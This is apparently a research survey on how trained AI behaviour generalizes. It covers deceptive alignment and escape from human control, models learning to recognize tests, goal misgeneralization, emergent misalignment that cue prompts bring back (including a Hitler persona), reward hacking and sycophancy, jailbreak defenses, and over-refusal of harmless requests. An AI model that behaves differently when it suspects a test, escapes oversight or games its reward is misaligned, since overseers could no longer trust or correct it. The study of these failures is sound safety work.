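Researchers disagree about how likely the bad cases are. The cue example would be most serious if the model had the wrong goal and behaved well in training so it could pursue that goal later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that this is very unlikely, partly because the long-term goals it requires would be hard to train. If he is right, models seldom have a strategic reason to behave differently in tests, which makes stable behavior more plausible. Even then, models could still respond to cues out of habit.

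In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a harder problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options, such as escaping human control, although nobody can safely test this behavior directly. In the terms used here, support overlap fails by design, because a test can imitate an opportunity to escape but offering a real one would be too dangerous. If the model can detect the difference between the two, it has a cue that no safe test can remove.

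*Value generalisation theory of change* adds that an AI that optimizes hard will search for unusual cases in which its stated goal and the intended result differ. The engineer replaced the river gauge for reasons unrelated to anyone's reliance on it, whereas a capable optimizer may steer toward situations in which a relation that held in testing fails.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests the more practical response of training on a wide range of generated scenarios about critical decisions. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its weights out of the developer's control. Training on such scenarios improves overlap because the dangerous cases are then closer to the training cases.

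Commenters on *Broadening the training set for alignment* objected that the hard part is finding held-out cases to measure whether the training worked. They also said that Anthropic had apparently done something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this had made the model better at recognizing tests. The author found this worrying. If training on critical scenarios teaches a model to recognize them as tests, it covers more situations but also strengthens the cues that distinguish tests from real use.

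In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith suggests that AIs with strange motivations might behave acceptably in new situations. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes that no human would make and can still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such AIs behaving acceptably when they are smarter than humans.

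His view also reduces how much has to stay fixed. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI's motivations have to produce safe behavior only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, so invariance over all 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts is unnecessary. A developer can reduce the risk further by limiting which inputs and tools reach the model. The motivations still have to work on the remaining dangerous inputs, and Carlsmith's concern is that they have to work the first time safety depends on them.

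## How does learned AI behaviour transfer in experiments?

Trained behaviour can fail to carry over for two reasons. If the intended rule and another rule work equally well in training, the model may learn the wrong one, and the mistake appears in a new setting even though the weights haven't changed. If someone trains the model further, the mechanism that produces its output changes, and it may behave differently even in a familiar setting. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by comparing one set of weights in two settings, or two sets of weights in one setting.

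### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of the first type uses CoinRun, a video game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

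The reward was the same in both settings (10 for the coin), and so were the agents' weights. The only problem was too little variation in training, where "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often, and more random levels helped further. Even the agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end did a little better than an agent that could not see the coin, so they had not ignored it completely.

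A second experiment suggests that the range of the variation matters as well as the amount. Agents learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and they later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner in every training maze. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in just a few training levels reduced the reliance on location more than small shifts in every maze did.

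Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels is enough because the coin determines the reward completely. An agent that follows the coin never does worse than one that runs right, and it does better in levels where the two behave differently. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label better than shape does, so ordinary training relies on color despite many counterexamples. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might also help in CoinRun. That would still require some levels with the coin elsewhere, because two rules that never make different choices are equally invariant.

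Sometimes the training data don't determine which rule is intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Either choice would have been consistent with its training, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time.

It is also hard to say that the CoinRun agents learned a single goal. The actor, the network that chooses the moves, learned to move right. The critic, the network that predicts future reward, learned to predict the most reward next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its predictions. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases.

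### How much variation is enough?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which a proxy goal, such as going to the corner, usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. They varied the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The required share can therefore differ tenfold between similar tasks, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

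Their theory explains why a small share may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels separates the goals, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average reward.

1. In the other levels, an agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing.
2. In the levels that separate the goals, it loses at most 1.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most α, so if α ≤ ε, training may accept it.

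An agent trained to within 2% of the best average could ignore the true goal in 1% of levels. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will produce it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the largest expected regret, where regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible agent in the same level. This objective is close to the worst-case risk used in invariance methods, except that each environment has its own baseline. The agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect agent would have zero regret everywhere. An agent whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level, and at most ε on average across any mix of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that training can produce, and it holds only if the reward is correct in them.

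In practice, an automated adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. In the game with cheese in the corner, all versions of this method produced agents with the right goal at a 1% share, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version, which could edit levels and used the best achievable reward in each, worked in all three games at every positive share tested. A version that estimated the best reward from the agent's own attempts did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. High scores were rare there, so it underestimated regret in the levels that mattered.

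Another approach is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers did this on levels with the coin elsewhere and report that the agent learned the correct goal. Like the methods that adapt to unlabeled inputs, this requires access to the new setting before the agent has to perform in it.

An agent's own success can also put it in situations it rarely saw in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. In games of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. When agents trained on these short games played games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had seen situations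 without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. The model had to ask the user for the unknown values before answering. It did this correctly for expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. All ten examples included a question to the user, so they didn't show whether to ask when nothing was missing.

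### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, changes the mechanism itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was about 20% on eight questions chosen after the results were known, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

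Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned models on either insecure or secure code, with two runs of each for every open model, and compared the results on 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as deception and violence. Because the test stayed the same and only the weights changed, any difference must come from the training. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Two of the open models did so in both training runs, and three did so in only one. The two that became misaligned in both runs had 235 and 671 billion parameters, and larger models generally showed bigger effects.

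They also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open models that became misaligned | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 12 of 12 |
| Correlation between model size and the effect | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Average share of the task learned when misalignment appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Could stopping early avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the task? | In 5 of 7 cases | In no case |

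The test sentences concern harm and safety, as did the bad advice used in training, which makes part of the medical result less surprising. A test of truthfulness was further from the training content, and only 7 of the 12 medical models got worse on it.

The evidence is mixed on how easily emergent misalignment can be avoided. For insecure code, stopping training early usually worked, and training GPT-4o at 3% of the normal learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment while keeping 98% of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that had better broad alignment with an equally low training loss. These results are compatible because a model stopped early has usually not reached the final loss.

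Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of open models by Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1% after fine-tuning, though still about ten times the rate before it. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that those models had at most 32 billion parameters, and that they also found almost no effect from insecure code in models of that size. Changing what a model learns before fine-tuning may not prevent the problem. The "Persona Subspace" paper also describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which models pretrained on four different mixes of data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that started with the lowest rate of misalignment.

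Fine-tuning aimed at one behaviour altered others. This matters for invariance because the causal argument for transfer assumes that mechanisms can change one at a time, but a network uses the same weights to write code and to answer questions about history. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations on training prompts and on test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the changes. The activations before fine-tuning also helped predict how aligned the model's answer to a given test question would be afterwards, so the side effects are at least partly predictable.

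### Tying a trait to a context

Inoculation prompting tries to limit the side effects by adding an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted trait, which gives the model a reason for the behaviour. The developer removes the instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this on two harmless traits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Both habits carried over to general conversation. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English but still often used capitals.

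Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Training lowers the loss on each example, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's answer. Suppose that the model would choose Spanish with a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss from that choice is 6.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so there is little left for training to reduce. Several of their experiments support this account:

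- Prompts that described the unwanted behaviour reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention it had no such effect.
- After they had taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish.
- The same method with "Alice", who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the method also substantially reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks, or unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow trait without the instruction, so that trait transferred while most of the broad misalignment didn't. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a similar result for a model whose training rewarded playful and brief answers. With an instruction that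 asked for brevity, the model kept almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

This is the opposite of an invariance method. It strengthens the link between the trait and the context, so the trait disappears when the context is removed. Whether the trait stays absent depends on how wide a range of situations the model treats as that context.

### When the trait comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this boundary for three remedies: inoculation, mixing harmless data into the harmful data, and training on harmless data afterwards. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues then added a cue from the training data to the same questions. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was often an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

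| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, the same teaching data | near zero | 0.3% |

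The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the context. This is the effect from the cue example in the last section, measured in an experiment. If the first model in the table were deployed and one in ten users asked for answers in that template, it would give misaligned answers to between 2.2% and 2.6% of questions, while the rate on a standard test would be at most 0.4%.

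The third row is more encouraging. The harmless chats did not contain the template, but training on them afterwards left little misalignment even when the template was present. Mixing them into the insecure code worked much less well. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that alignment training can carry over to contexts it doesn't include.

Another experiment shows how a cue can become attached to a trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes, and all of them, contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry, and to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip. The model hadn't misread its examples, since "poison the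 dish if it contains fish" was the correct rule for the training data. The harmless recipes taught it to limit the harmful behaviour to fish, and this condition then spread from recipes to other topics related to the sea.

Inoculation can create the same kind of condition. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 examples in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless ones. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Nine of ten models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was present. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. A second inoculation prompt worked much better,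 and the persona came back only with prompts very close to the original, so results from one prompt don't necessarily apply to another.

How the training data were produced also matters. In one experiment, models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, repeating the inoculation prompt later produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With the self-written answers, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also helped, but neither change eliminated the misaligned answers. This is relevant to current practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training, where models learn from their own outputs.

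Early stopping can also leave misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their early-stopped models with prompts designed to bring it out. One large model did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code, but the other behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

Two later studies suggest that the boundary depends more on the model's internal representation of the context than on its literal meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in its inoculation prompts. Every tested prompt that contained the word raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often didn't help. Replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought the behaviour back, though this varied a lot between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found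 that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if it produces internal activations close to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between texts. A developer with access to the activations might therefore be able to look for dangerous prompts before users find them.

### Reward models and their shortcuts

Developers also train models to predict human judgments. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

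P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The developer then trains a language model to produce answers with high scores. If people's preferred answers were often long, or often agreed with the user, the reward model may give points for length or agreement. The language model then learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better, so training changes the data in a way that makes length a worse sign of quality.

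This shortcut resembles the river gauge, and researchers have tried to remove it in several ways. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) built a test in which correct answers came with the phrase "Yes, you are right," so that researchers could check how often a trained model's responses contained the phrase. As in Colored MNIST, the researchers added the misleading feature themselves, which gives a clean measurement but doesn't show how strong such a link is in ordinary preference data.

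Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), adds pairs of answers that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, and labels each pair a tie. A tie means each answer should have a 50% probability of being preferred, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. The loss is 0.69 for equal scores and 1.13 for scores that differ by 2, so training pushes the scores together. Crome also includes pairs in which the quality of an answer improves or gets worse. All the versions with ties were more robust than the one that used only changes in quality. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of change are hard to separate. For example, correcting a mistake may also make an answer longer.

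*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part. It reports scores much less sensitive to length in mathematical reasoning, and to agreement in conversation, than those of strong competing methods. Sensitivity to length was measured by plotting the average score against the length of the answers that people preferred. A slope in such a plot doesn't prove that the model uses length as a shortcut. If 60% of short answers and 80% of long ones were correct, even a perfect judge of correctness would give long answers higher scores on average. Using only preferred answers reduces this problem but may not remove it. Comparing scores for the same answer with and without padding would be a stricter test.

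The answers in that plot also came from the same distribution as the training data. A reward model that ignores length on these answers may still rely on another shortcut when a language model is optimized against it. Testing for that requires training a language model on the reward model's scores and asking people to judge its answers.

### Training for consistency

In consistency training, the developer decides in advance which parts of a prompt should make no difference. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from a plain prompt that the model handles well and add something irrelevant, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, or a story that disguises a harmful request. They call the result a wrapped prompt. The model learns to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the plain one. They compared two versions:

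- Output consistency trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the answer that it gave to the plain prompt.
- Activation consistency trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the plain prompt, over the ending that the two prompts share.

An initial experiment tested whether internal consistency could help. Copying the activations from the plain prompt into a small model while it processed the wrapped prompt raised the rate at which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%.

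The training carried over to new questions. Irpan and colleagues trained on three sets of questions, including school science, and tested on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Both versions of the training reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about equally, and neither reduced accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Output consistency slightly raised accuracy in two of the models.

For disguised harmful requests, they trained on 830 to 1,330 examples and tested on other collections of requests, using both disguises from training and new ones. On one of these collections, output consistency reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table shows averages over two collections of attacks and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

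| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output consistency | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output consistency stopped far more attacks, but it also led the model to refuse more harmless requests. The size of this increase is uncertain because the tests included only 191 harmless requests, all chosen to look suspicious. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than the table shows.

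The choice of training examples may partly explain why the model refused harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. Because the correct response was always a refusal, "refuse anything that looks like this" fitted the data as well as "ignore the disguise", which is the same problem as in CoinRun. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix it, but did not test this.

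Stable outputs didn't mean that the model's internal processing was stable. In tests on a smaller model, output consistency moved the activations for the plain and wrapped prompts further apart, while activation consistency brought them closer without making the model much more likely to produce the target answers. A developer who sees the same answers to both prompts therefore can't conclude that the model processes them in the same way, which matters if the developer plans to rely on that process in a new context.

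Consistency training also assumes that the model already behaves well on the plain prompt. If it doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe. Since the developer chooses what to treat as irrelevant, the model may also learn to ignore something that matters in another context, such as a user's statement that they are a doctor.

Consistency training might also repair the conditional behaviour that inoculation leaves behind. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the inoculation prompt back into an inoculated model's input and trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt. This training directly covers only that prompt, so the paper also tests the model with paraphrases, generic instructions and indirect requests for a persona, any of which could bring the trait back.
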